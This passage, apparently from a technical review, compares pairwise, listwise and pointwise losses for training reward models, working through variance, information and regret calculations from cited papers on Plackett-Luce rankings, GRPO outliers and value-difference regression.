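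If the limit is on the number of pairs, the advantage can reverse. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) states the standard result that, for N independent observations, the average over all pairs has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of a pairwise loss, but computing it takes a number of calculations that grows with N². *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) compares using every pair from a small sample of p observations with drawing the same number of pairs at random from the whole dataset. The random pairs came within 5% of the lowest achievable error at p = 50, while the small sample needed p above 80 and about twice the computing time. *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means* (2022) explains that the small sample does worse because its M pairs contain only about √M observations, so its variance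 falls only in proportion to 1/√M.

The slope example gives the same answer when each item has its own error. A group of eight has 28 pairs but contributes only 7τ² to S, whereas 28 pairs from different prompts contribute 28τ². The pairs within a group reuse the same eight errors. If a judge instead makes an independent error of variance 2v in each comparison, the group's 28 comparisons are worth as much, on average, as 28 from different prompts. A developer who pays a judge for each comparison should therefore find out whether repeated comparisons of the same response share an error.

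### One misread reward

All these formulas require v to be finite, and they describe noise well only when extreme errors are rare. Wang also simulates groups of four with Cauchy noise, whose errors are so extreme that it has no finite variance. A contrast of independent Cauchy errors has a spread proportional to Σ|w_i|, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. That sum is 2 for both a pair difference and an item minus the mean of the others, whatever the group size, so averaging over more items does not reduce the spread.

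Even one extreme error can undo a group. Suppose the judge misreads the reward of D, the worst of the four example responses, as +10 instead of −1. A softmax target, which turns rewards into the probabilities that a model should learn, gives D a share of

e¹⁰/(e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e¹⁰) = 22,026/22,038 = 0.9995

D's correct probability is 0.032. In Wang's listwise loss, the gradient for each item is proportional to p − q, where p is the item's current probability and q is its target. A model that already has the correct probabilities would therefore get a gradient of −0.967 for D and +0.644 for A, so the update would raise D and lower A.

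The error affects hard pair labels less, because they record only the winner. D now wrongly beats A, B and C, but A still beats B and C, and B still beats C, so three of the six labels remain correct. All six labels would be the same if the judge had misread D's reward as +1,000.

Comparing items in pairs does not by itself protect against a misread reward. In the slope example, with feature values of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and a true slope of 1, the all-pairs squared loss gives a slope of −2.3 after the misreading, exactly as the centred loss does. If nine other groups with perfect rewards are added, the combined slope is 0.67. If the misread value is +100, the combined slope is −2.03, so one bad score outweighs 39 correct ones. The hard labels help because they limit how much any comparison can contribute. Soft labels do so too, because they are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The Bradley-Terry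 formula turns D's false lead of 8 over A into a label of 0.9997 and leaves the label for A and B at 0.73.

Methods that use the whole group can limit errors in the same way. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values from 2 for the top-ranked response to −2 for the bottom one. The table compares how three group methods treat the example.

| Method | A | B | C | D, misread as +10 | A's lead over B before the error | A's lead over B after it |
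|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax target | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.9995 | 0.41 | 0.0002 |
| GRPO advantage | −0.32 | −0.57 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Rank-based advantage | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

All three methods put D first, but only the rank-based one preserves A's lead over B. Its advantages also contain the same information as the hard pair labels, so they can be calculated from either ranks or pairs. Without ties, a response's rank-based advantage is the difference between its pairwise wins and losses, multiplied by 2/(K − 1). After the misreading, A has two wins and one loss, so its advantage is 2/3.

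Softmax shares never exceed 1 and GRPO advantages never exceed √(K − 1), but these limits don't stop one extreme reward from inflating the denominator that every item in the group shares. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that as one reward grows without limit, its GRPO advantage approaches √(K − 1), all the others approach −1/√(K − 1), and the differences among the correctly scored responses vanish. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) uses softmax weights with rewards divided by a temperature as low as 0.1. At that temperature, a response with reward 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with reward 0, so even rewards between 0 and 1 can reproduce the ratio in the example.

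A more robust centre doesn't solve the problem either. When the policy learns online, Wang subtracts the group's median from every reward and divides by the median absolute deviation before taking the softmax. In the example, the median is 1.5 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so D's share remains 0.9995. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the centre and scale are unaffected by the outlier, the outlier's advantage can grow without limit, and if the scale grows enough to keep it bounded, the other advantages shrink towards zero.

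Their remedy is to compress each reward's distance u from a robust centre before computing the scale:

χ(u) = u/√(1 + (u/κ)²)

Small distances barely change, and no distance can exceed κ. With κ = 2 and the median as the centre (the full method uses a more elaborate one), A's lead over B in the example is 0.81, compared with 0.25 under GRPO. D still comes first, because nobody can tell from these four numbers alone that its score is wrong.

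This difference matters more in large groups because they are more likely to contain an outlier. If each score independently has a 5% chance of being an outlier, at least one appears in 10% of pairs, 19% of groups of four and 34% of groups of eight. One large outlier can distort the whole group if the comparisons share a denominator, but if each comparison has its own limit, the outlier affects only the K − 1 pairs that contain it, or 2/K of the total. The expected share of affected pairs is then about 10% for every group size.

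## How much does a ranking tell compared with separate pairs?

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise results but gives only about as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons. A ranking of eight implies 28 results and gives about as much information as 10.6 comparisons. Both figures assume equally good responses and a judge who follows the Plackett-Luce model. The implied results give less information than separate ones because they come from a single judgement, so they cannot form cycles.

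With numerical scores, the noise was an error of variance v added to each reward. In a ranking, it is the chance that the judge puts the worse response first. Since there are no numerical errors to average, we have to calculate the gain from a longer list using the probabilities of the rankings.

### Two ways to fit the same rankings

Zhu and colleagues study n rankings of K responses each. The reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features and θ the unknown weights. They estimate θ both by fitting whole rankings with Plackett-Luce (the joint fit) and by splitting the rankings into pairs and fitting those with Bradley-Terry (the split fit).

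They measure error by the difference between the predicted and true reward gaps, squared, averaged over all pairs in the data, and square-rooted. Leaving out a small regularisation term, Theorem 4.1 bounds this error for the joint fit, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

C √{K⁴ [d + log(1/δ)] / (γ²n)}

Here C is a constant, and γ measures how predictable the judge's choices can become when rewards are far apart. Theorem 4.2 gives the same bound for the split fit, but without K⁴ and with a larger, more favourable γ.

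Moving from K = 2 to K = 8 multiplies the joint bound by 16, while the split bound does not change. This doesn't establish that splitting is more accurate, because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be. Zhu and colleagues say the dependence on K in Theorem 4.1 is probably loose, and they attribute the apparent advantage of splitting to their analysis of the joint fit.

Another reason the true error cannot grow like this is that, under Plackett-Luce, the order of any two responses in a ranking follows Bradley-Terry, whatever else is in the list. A developer could pick two responses from each group in advance, ignore the rest of the ranking, and get the precision of ordinary pairs. In large samples, the joint fit is at least as precise as a fit to any pairs chosen this way.

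Theorem 4.3 makes the large-sample comparison exact. The joint estimate, minus the truth and multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with variance I⁻¹, where I is the Fisher information in one ranking. For the split estimate the variance is

V = Σ⁻¹ E[GGᵀ] Σ⁻¹

G is the gradient of the split loss on one ranking and Σ is the average curvature of that loss. If the pairs really were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal Σ and the variance would be Σ⁻¹. Because they overlap, E[GGᵀ] is larger. A classical theorem then guarantees that V is never smaller than I⁻¹. (The formula printed for I counts every pair in both orders, which doubles it. Halving it makes the two variances agree at K = 2, where the methods are identical.)

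Zhu and colleagues check this by simulation. They draw the features and θ from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, generate between 10 and 500 rankings, and fit them both ways for K = 4 and K = 9. The error of both fits shrinks as the number of rankings grows. The joint fit has the smaller error, and the gap is larger at K = 9.

### The case of equal rewards

Theorem 4.3 doesn't show how large the difference is. The simplest case to work out by hand has one feature z, reward θz, and a true θ of zero, so all responses are equally good and every ranking is equally likely. The calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the theorem and arithmetic. Let S be the sum of (z − group mean)² within one group.

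For the joint fit, the information in each successive choice is the variance of z under the choice probabilities. With equal rewards, each of the j remaining responses has probability 1/j, and the responses that remain are a random subset of the group. Their variance is on average (1 − 1/j) S/(K − 1). Adding up the choices from j = 2 to K gives

S/(K − 1) × Σⱼ (1 − 1/j) = S (K − H_K)/(K − 1), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

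The split fit takes three steps.

1. Each pair contributes (z_i − z_j)²/4 to the curvature, since the Bradley-Terry probability is 1/2. By the all-pairs identity for squared differences, the total is KS/4.
2. The gradient is half the sum of z times each response's wins minus losses. In ranked order, wins minus losses run K − 1, K − 3, …, −(K − 1), and their squares add up to K(K² − 1)/3. In a random order, the gradient therefore has variance (1/4) × S/(K − 1) × K(K² − 1)/3 = K(K + 1)S/12.
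3. The information is the squared curvature divided by the variance of the gradient, (KS/4)² / [K(K + 1)S/12] = S × 3K/[4(K + 1)].

The table gives the information in one ranking as a multiple of S.

| K | Joint fit | Split fit | Efficiency of the split | Information if the pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
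| Very large | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No limit |

Splitting never loses more than a quarter of the information in this case, and it loses much less for lists short enough for people to rank. The standard error of the split fit is 3% larger than that of the joint fit at K = 4 and 7% larger at K = 9.

S grows with the size of the group. If z has variance τ² among the responses to a prompt, S averages (K − 1)τ², so a ranking gives information (K − H_K)τ² under the joint fit. That is 0.50τ² for a pair, 1.92τ² for a group of four and 5.28τ² for a group of eight. Dividing by the pair's 0.50τ² shows that a ranking of four gives as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons, and a ranking of eight as much as 10.6. After splitting, these figures are 3.6 and 9.3.

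In Zhu and colleagues' error measure, the joint fit's squared error in large samples is about 4/n for pairs, 1.04/n for groups of four and 0.38/n for groups of eight. The squared error in this example therefore falls by a factor of more than ten between K = 2 and K = 8, while the squared bound in Theorem 4.1 grows by a factor of 256.

Longer lists also provide more information per response: 0.66τ² for groups of eight, compared with 0.25τ² for pairs, which is 2.6 times as much. With numerical scores, the same change in group size gave only 1.75 times as much. In both cases, a larger group gives a better estimate of the group's centre, but a rank also becomes more detailed as the list grows. For example, ranking first of eight is stronger evidence of a response's quality than ranking first of two.

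A full ranking can give more information about the rewards than a least-squares fit to the noisy scores behind it. A Plackett-Luce judge behaves as if adding independent Gumbel noise, which has variance 1.64, to each reward and sorting the totals. Ordinary least squares on the totals would give information S/1.64 = 0.61S. The joint fit gets 0.64S from the order of just four totals, because it uses the shape of the noise and least squares does not.

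### Why splitting loses anything

At equal rewards, each method amounts to assigning a number to each place in the ranking and checking whether z correlates with it. For four responses, the split fit uses 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are half the difference between each response's wins and losses. The joint fit uses 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The split fit weights every step down the ranking equally, while the joint fit gives the step from third to fourth three times the weight of the step from first to second.

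This is because a judge produces a Plackett-Luce ranking by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining responses. The judge passed over the last response three times, first among four responses, then among three, then among two. The first response won only one choice, which it had a 25% chance of winning if all the rewards were equal.

The joint fit's advantage therefore depends on the judge's noise having this lopsided form. If each response's noise came from a symmetric logistic distribution instead, evenly spaced numbers would be the best possible choice near equal rewards, and the split would be the more precise way to tell whether the feature matters.

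Unequal rewards widen the difference somewhat. If the four responses have true rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the feature equals the reward (so θ = 1), summing over all 24 rankings gives information of 1.37 for the joint fit and 1.24 for the split. The split's efficiency is therefore 0.90, compared with 0.94 for equal rewards. Both information values are well below those from the equal-reward formula (3.19 and 3.00, since S = 5), because the judge nearly always puts A above D, and seeing that order again adds little information.

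### Counting the same evidence more than once

The last column of the table matters when someone treats split pairs as separate data. The split estimate still converges to the truth, but the curvature of its loss, which standard software uses to compute error bars, is too large by a factor of (K + 1)/3. The apparent information is 1.67 times the real information for groups of four and three times for groups of eight.

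For InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses, the factor would range from 1.67 to 3.33. A ranking of nine splits into 36 pairs, which together provide only as much evidence as 10.8 separate comparisons. This helps explain why Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs, since later updates on a response mostly repeated earlier ones. A single pass over such data is somewhat like several passes over a smaller dataset. The formula is for a model with one weight, so it can't predict how badly a 6-billion-parameter network will overfit.

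Keeping each ranking's pairs together to reduce overfitting changes how often the model updates on each response, but not the loss function. The reward model still fits separate pairs, so it gives up the few per cent of precision that a joint fit would have kept, which is a small problem compared with the overfitting.

Other developers discard most of the pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) reports that in many academic studies, researchers score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and lowest. With a noisy judge, this also distorts the estimated gaps between responses. In the running example, the true gap between A and B is 1. A Plackett-Luce judge puts A first and B last in 3.4% of rankings, and B first and A last in 0.25%. A therefore wins these pairs by 14 to 1, and a Bradley-Terry fit to them would give a gap of 2.6. For C and D, which also differ by 1, it would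 give 1.2.

As with pairs chosen by their noisy scores, the distortion arises because the judge's answer decides which pairs survive.

### When the learner chooses the groups

For two years after Zhu and colleagues' paper, no theoretical result in preference-based learning showed a guarantee improving with longer rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) list the earlier bounds in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. Ignoring factors that don't involve K, the length of the ranking, Zhu and colleagues' bound grows with K², and two others grow with K³. Lee, Yi and Oh find this counterintuitive because a ranking contains more information than a pair.

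They study an online setting. In each of T rounds a prompt arrives, the learner selects up to K responses, and a judge ranks them. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, starts with the pair of responses whose comparison would teach it most, then adds one response at a time as long as the average uncertainty of the group doesn't fall. The measure of success is the reward that the final policy gives up compared with always choosing the best response. If every group has K responses, the main term of their bound is

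d/√(KT)

Quadrupling the group size K halves the error bound, just as quadrupling the number of rounds T would. This agrees with the equal-reward calculation, where the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, so the standard error falls roughly as 1/√K. The paper also proves that no method can do better than order d/(K√T) in the worst case, which leaves a factor of √K between its upper and lower bounds.

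The bounds for the joint and split fits have the same main term but differ in a second term, which starts out very large and shrinks faster with T. This second term is d²K⁴/(κT) for the joint fit and d²/(κT) for the split, where κ = e^(−6B) and B limits the size of θ. The joint bound therefore still contains K⁴, but now only in the second term. With d = 5, K = 5 and B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term becomes the larger one only after about 8 trillion rounds for the joint fit and 20 million for the split.

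The experiments are more persuasive than the bound here. In a simulation with those values of d and B and 100 candidate responses per prompt, larger groups already gave better policies within 200 rounds under both fits, for K from 2 to 10. The split fit did better than the joint one. At K = 5, it gave up about 0.02 in reward after 200 rounds, compared with 0.04 for the joint fit.

This result does not necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that the joint fit is more precise, because the two papers compare different things. Zhu and colleagues fit the same fixed rankings to convergence. M-AUPO passes over each ranking once, and the choice of loss also affects which responses it selects. To score a candidate group under the joint loss, the algorithm needs an average over possible rankings, which it can only approximate, while the split loss needs no such average. Lee, Yi and Oh attribute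 the difference to this approximation. Their control supports this explanation, because the two losses gave almost the same result, about 0.07 and 0.08, when the groups were drawn at random.

They then tested the split version on two real collections of answers, one with 100 candidates per question and one with seven. The policy again improved as K rose from 2 to 7. The rankings came from true rewards supplied by an existing reward model, so they were exactly as reliable with seven answers as with two, which may not be the case when a person does the ranking.

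### When the judge names only the winner

Picking the best of eight responses takes less work than ranking all eight, but it loses nearly all of the gain from larger groups.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, consider a pool of J items with no shared features, so that results for one item reveal nothing about the quality of another except through comparison. In each round the learner picks K of them and sees the winner. It must find an item that would beat the best one with probability above 1/2 − ε, and be right with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that the number of rounds needed is at least of order

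(J/ε²) log(1/δ)

This limit does not depend on the group size K. The paper's algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of it, so groups of 50 are no better than pairs, except perhaps by a constant factor. If the judge instead ranks the top m items of the group, the limit falls to (J/(mε²)) log(1/δ), and the paper's algorithms nearly reach that too.

*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) reports the same pattern when the goal is to rank the whole pool. Winner feedback gives no improvement over pairs, while a ranking of the top m cuts the number of rounds by a factor of m. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) studies a learner that is penalized for every poor item it shows while learning. The minimum total penalty grows with (J/m) log T, again regardless of the maximum group size. The paper's algorithm never shows more than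 m + 1 items at once, because that is enough to fill a ranking of the top m.

Saha and Gopalan attribute the winner result to competition. A larger group tests more items at once, but a good item has to beat K − 1 rivals instead of one, so it wins less often and each round gives less information about it.

These effects can offset each other exactly. Suppose 16 items of about equal quality are split into groups of K, and the learner wants the estimated reward difference between any two items in the same group to have variance 0.04. After t rounds of winner feedback on a group, that variance is 2K/t. Eight pairs therefore need 100 rounds each, four groups of four need 200 each, and two groups of eight need 400 each. The total is 800 rounds in all three cases.

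Saha and Gopalan's proof depends on how different the feedback would look if another item were the best. Each further place in the ranking adds about as much to this difference as the first. They also offer an intuition based on counting outcomes. A ranking of the top m from K items has about m log K bits of information, m times as many as a single winner. This gives the right ratio here, but counting bits is a poor guide in general. By the same measure, naming the best of eight gives three bits and naming the better of two gives one, yet the best of eight doesn't let the learner finish three times sooner, because most of those bits reflect chance.

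The slope example, in which all items share one weight, gives nearly the same results. The table shows the information in one answer from the judge when the rewards are equal and τ² = 1.

| K | Winner only | Top two in order | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.73 | 5.28 |

The information from picking a winner rises with K but always stays below 1, which is twice the value for a pair. Results stated only up to a constant factor, like those above, don't show this gain. Information per response falls from 0.25 for pairs to 0.11 for groups of eight, so large groups are a poor choice for a developer who pays for each response to be written or read and asks only for the best.

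Unequal rewards make the later places in a ranking less informative, but still useful. In the running example, the information is 0.62 from the judge's first choice, 0.49 from the second and 0.26 from the third. Knowing only the winner also gives little information about the weaker responses. C or D comes first in only 12% of rankings, so if the judge names only the winner, about 12 of every 100 answers help show which of the two is better.

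*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports an earlier experiment, on simulated driving and a lunar lander, that agrees with these figures. It compared a learner that used full rankings with one that used only the preferred option, over 25 queries. The learner that used rankings learned significantly faster with both three and five options. Ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five. At equal rewards, the formulas give 1.17 for ranking three and 0.80 for choosing from five, so they predict a slightly larger benefit from ranking than the experiment found.

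### Judges who do not follow Plackett-Luce

Much of this depends on a property of the Plackett-Luce model. The odds of choosing A over B are the same whichever other items are present. In the running example, A's odds against B are 2.7 to 1 both when the judge compares only those two and when the judge chooses among all four responses. Without this property, pairs extracted from a list need not behave like pairs that a judge has compared directly.

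Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, study what still holds when the ratio of two items' chances of winning can vary with the group. In their more general setting, the judge adds independent noise to each item's true value and picks the item with the highest total. The noise may be Gaussian, uniform, exponential or of several other kinds. They define an item's advantage ratio over another as its chance of winning a group divided by the other's chance, and they take the lowest value of this ratio over all groups of size K. If that value exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the difference between the items' true values, counting wins and losses in split pairs still identifies a near-best item. They show that this condition holds for all the common kinds of noise they consider.

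The number of rounds is of order J/(c²ε²) × log(K/δ), where c depends on the noise and not on K. Using rankings of the top m again divides this number by m. Saha and Gopalan had earlier called the special property of Plackett-Luce crucial to splitting, but they withdraw that claim here.

The guarantee covers which item is best, but not the size of the gaps between items. Suppose the noise is exponential with mean 1 and A's value exceeds B's by 1. In a direct comparison, A's odds are 4.4 to 1, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.5 in a Bradley-Terry model. In a group with very strong competitors, A's odds against B fall towards 2.7 to 1, a gap of 1. A is ahead in both cases, but a reward model trained on pairs split from lists of different lengths would receive inconsistent evidence about how far ahead. This hardly matters for choosing the best response, but it might matter for policy training,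 where the size of a reward difference affects the size of the update.

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) also works with winner feedback beyond Plackett-Luce, and aims to recover a whole ranking while accounting for the differences in value between items.

Both fits are also sensitive to small changes in near-certain preferences. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A and C then have equal scores. If A's rate against B rises to 99.9%, the model's probability that A beats C goes from 50% to 91%. Xu and Kankanhalli, cited by Katkuri and colleagues, find the same problem in Plackett-Luce, the listwise model, but prove that this model is strictly less sensitive than the pairwise one.

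In their 2020 paper, Saha and Gopalan assume that noise is independent between items and leave correlated noise for future work. Responses sampled from one language model are often close paraphrases. If a judge overrates one of them, the judge will probably overrate its near-copies too, so a single mistake affects several places in the ranking.

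## What is gained and lost by learning only differences?

Learning only from differences protects a reward model from shared offsets, but it discards each group's average score. That average can make the fitted reward more precise. It is also the most direct evidence of how answers to different prompts compare, so a model trained without it may rank the answers to each prompt well and still be wrong about which prompts have the better answers.

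### Fitting scores or fitting gaps

Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches on the same numerical scores. Their data contain n prompts with K responses each, all sampled from one fixed policy. The true reward is f(x, a) + b(x), and each observed score r adds independent noise with variance at most σ². The model must be able to represent f, but b can be any function of the prompt. Two methods then choose a reward function g from the same set of candidates:

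- Value regression (VR) minimises the average of [g(x, a_i) − r_i]² over all items.
- Value-difference regression (VDR) minimises the average of {[g(x, a_i) − g(x, a_j)] − [r_i − r_j]}² over all pairs within a group.

The all-pairs loss equals the centred squared loss up to a constant factor, so we are comparing keeping each group's mean error with discarding it. This holds for groups of any size.

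Lee and colleagues judge both methods by their centred error, the mean squared error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average error. This error limits the regret, the reward lost on average by picking the response with the highest predicted reward instead of the best one:

regret ≤ 2√(C − 1) × √(centred error)

C is large when the data rarely include a response that some candidate function would rank first. The multiplier is 5.3 if each such response has a probability of 1/8, and 20 if each has a probability of 1/100.

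### The two bounds, term by term

Suppose first that there are M candidate functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the centred errors satisfy

VR: error ≤ 2ε + [(22F² + 4FR)/n + 18σ²/N] log(M/δ)

VDR: error ≤ (8/3) [7F²/n + (12σ² + 8FR)/N] log(2M/δ)

F is the largest size of any candidate's prediction, and R is the largest size of any observed score, including its offset. The misspecification error ε is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate achieves against the true reward. (The theorem as printed divides 2ε by n, but its proof does not.)

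| Source of error | In the VR bound | In the VDR bound |
|---|---|---|
| Offset that no candidate can fit (ε) | Never shrinks | Absent |
| Differences between prompts (F²) | Shrinks with the number of prompts, n | Shrinks with n |
| Size of the scores (FR) | Shrinks with n | Shrinks with the number of items, N |
| Noise in the scores (σ²) | Shrinks with N | Shrinks with N |

The F² term still shrinks only with more prompts. The FR term differs between the two bounds. Under VR, a prompt's offset enters the errors of all K responses with the same sign, so averaging over the responses doesn't reduce it. Under VDR, the offset cancels, leaving only the largest possible noise, which is independent between responses and so averages out.

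With F = 1, R = 10, σ² = 1, 1,000 prompts, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, raising K from 8 to 64 lowers the VDR bound from 0.52 to 0.24. The VR bound falls only from 0.64 to 0.62, even with its 2ε term left out.

The 2ε term can overstate the harm. If the offset is unrelated to the candidates' predictions, VR still finds the right function once it has enough prompts. VR fails when a wrong function fits the shifted scores better than the right one does. Suppose response A makes up nine tenths of the data and B the rest, and B is better by 1. The rater adds 2 to every score, so A gets 2 and B gets 3. One candidate correctly predicts 0 for A and 1 for B, and the other predicts 1 for A and 0 for B. The correct candidate has a mean squared error of 4, while the wrong one has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. VR therefore picks the wrong candidate, and more data make that choice more certain. VDR picks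 the correct candidate because that candidate's predicted gap of 1 matches the observed gap.

Adding an intercept would fix VR here because the offset is the same for every prompt, but an intercept cannot absorb an offset that varies across prompts. Lee and colleagues prove that when the set of candidates is finite, VR's regret can persist as prompts accumulate, while the probability that VDR's regret is zero approaches one.

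### Why neither method always wins

For linear rewards, g(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), the VR bound again contains terms that depend on ε and the VDR bound doesn't. With no offset, those terms vanish. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds become

VR: σ²d/N + R²α₀²d/N²

VDR: σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N²

Here d is the number of features, and d_C is the number of independent directions in which the features of responses to one prompt differ. The constant α₀ measures how far the most extreme feature vector exceeds a typical one, and α_C measures the same for the difference between two responses' feature vectors.

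Either constant can be much larger than the other. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a single feature equals 2 for 1% of responses and 1 for the rest. Here α₀ is 1.97 and α_C is 7.1, because only differences between responses are informative and two responses rarely differ. Their other example has two features, one that marks 1% of prompts and one that is +1 or −1 depending on the response. There α₀ is 7.1 and α_C is 1.4, because the rare feature is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the differences and VDR never has to estimate its weight. The d_C in VDR's leading term is never larger than d, but a sharper analysis of VR replaces d with a number that is at most d_C. Without an offset, VR's main noise term is therefore no larger than VDR's.

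The following example illustrates the trade-off with standard errors calculated from the least-squares formulas. The reward depends on two unrelated features: the number of correct steps in an answer and how technical it is. The number of correct steps varies only within prompts, with variance 1. Technicality depends mostly on the question, so it has variance 1 between prompts but only 0.01 within them. There are 1,000 prompts with eight responses each, and the noise variance is 1.

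| Quantity | VR | VDR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the weight on correct steps | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Standard error of the weight on technicality | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| The same, with an unrelated offset of variance 1 | 0.033 | 0.12 |
| Bias in that weight if raters add 0.5 per unit of a prompt's average technicality | 0.50 | 0 |

VDR estimates the weight on technicality about eleven times less precisely than VR, because it uses only the small differences within prompts. How much an offset harms VR depends more on its correlation with the features than on its size. A large offset unrelated to technicality makes VR less precise, but VR is still much better than VDR. An offset that rises with technicality does much more harm, because VR's estimate of the value of technical answers then includes the raters' generosity toward technical questions. In this example, VDR becomes the better method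 once raters add more than about 0.12 per unit of technicality.

VDR's imprecise weight on technicality does little harm as long as the policy chooses among responses like those in the data, which hardly differ in technicality. VDR's centred error is 0.00029, compared with 0.00013 for VR without an offset. The imprecision matters more if the policy can find a response three units more technical than the alternatives, because the standard error of that response's predicted advantage is then 0.36 under VDR and 0.03 under VR.

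### A simulation and a test on language-model responses

Lee and colleagues built a simulation to show both regimes. Each prompt is a random point on a sphere in five dimensions, and the eight possible actions are the corners of a cube. The true reward depends on the prompt and on which of two opposite faces of the cube contains the action. For each prompt, the policy that generates the data picks one face more often and the other with probability q. Without the offset, the reward has a mean square of 1. The offset has a root mean square of β, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both methods fit 20 datasets for each of eight versions of the problem, and each dataset has 200 prompts with eight actions each. The table gives VR's regret minus VDR's, so positive numbers mean that VDR had lower regret.

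| q | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.5686 |
| 0.02 | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 0.10 | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.1978 |
| 0.50 | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

Without an offset, VR had the lower regret in all eight versions for every q. At q = 0.02, an offset of β = 0.5 was enough to reverse the order. At q = 0.5, the offset had little effect at any size, because it was uncorrelated with the features when both faces were equally common.

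As long as both faces appeared in the data, VDR was at most 0.004 worse than VR and up to 0.25 better. This holds even at q = 0.02, where differences within prompts make up only 8% of the reward's mean square. VDR fails badly only at q = 0, where no group contains actions from both faces. The differences then contain only noise, but VR can still learn the effect of a face by comparing prompts.

A developer who doesn't know β or q can use the data to choose how to weight the two losses. Lee and colleagues also minimised a weighted mixture of the losses and chose the weight by cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the prompts and testing on the rest. They tested with the VDR loss because the VR loss would favour fits that absorb the offset. For every q above zero, the regret was close to that of the better method. At q = 0 the procedure did worse, because the test loss cannot measure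 errors in a direction in which no observed pair differs.

Their second experiment used 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets, including chat, mathematics, coding and summarisation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three public reward models scored them. Lee and colleagues represented each response by 3,072 numbers from inside the small model and fitted linear versions of VR (with an intercept) and VDR to 800 prompts. For each of the other 200 prompts, each method picked one of the 1,000 responses. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, VDR had significantly lower regret than VR under all three reward models. At 512 responses, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

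That is far more than the four to nine responses per prompt that InstructGPT's labellers ranked, and the paper reports no such consistent advantage for smaller groups. The models were also linear and had only a limited ability to learn each prompt's offset, which favours differencing. Lee and colleagues also cite mixed results from earlier work. Pairwise training outperformed pointwise training for mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

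### The level that differences leave open

A pairwise loss does not determine the overall level of each prompt's rewards. This is a problem when a developer filters a large dataset by score or applies one cut-off score to every prompt.

Softmax list losses have the same limit. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, prove that for any loss that ignores a constant added to all of a prompt's scores, including the Plackett-Luce and DPO losses, the gradients for those scores sum to zero, whether there are two responses or eight. In the running example, if the judge names A the winner, the gradients of the softmax loss at the true rewards are −0.356 for A and +0.237, +0.087 and +0.032 for the others. Training raises A's score and lowers the rest, but the gradients don't push the group's average score up or down.

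Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the level matters for filtering. They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters as reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. They used three losses, all of which minimised the spread of the errors within each group of four. The first also used the group's mean rating as a target for its mean reward, which makes the loss ordinary pointwise regression, or VR. The second, a control, used the mean rating of another, randomly assigned prompt as the target. The third had no target for the mean, which makes it equivalent to VDR. They then had each reward model score the responses to 1,123 new prompts, and compared the human helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, of the 30% that each model scored highest.

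| Model size | Pair accuracy within prompts, correct means | Pair accuracy within prompts, no means | Gain in selected helpfulness from correct means, compared with no means | The same gain, compared with random means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.734 | 0.742 | 0.095 | 0.122 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.118 | 0.111 |

The model trained only on differences was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt and worse at selecting answers across prompts. Adding the correct means helped with all five random seeds. Adding random means did not help, so the benefit came from the means being correct, not from having an extra term in the loss.

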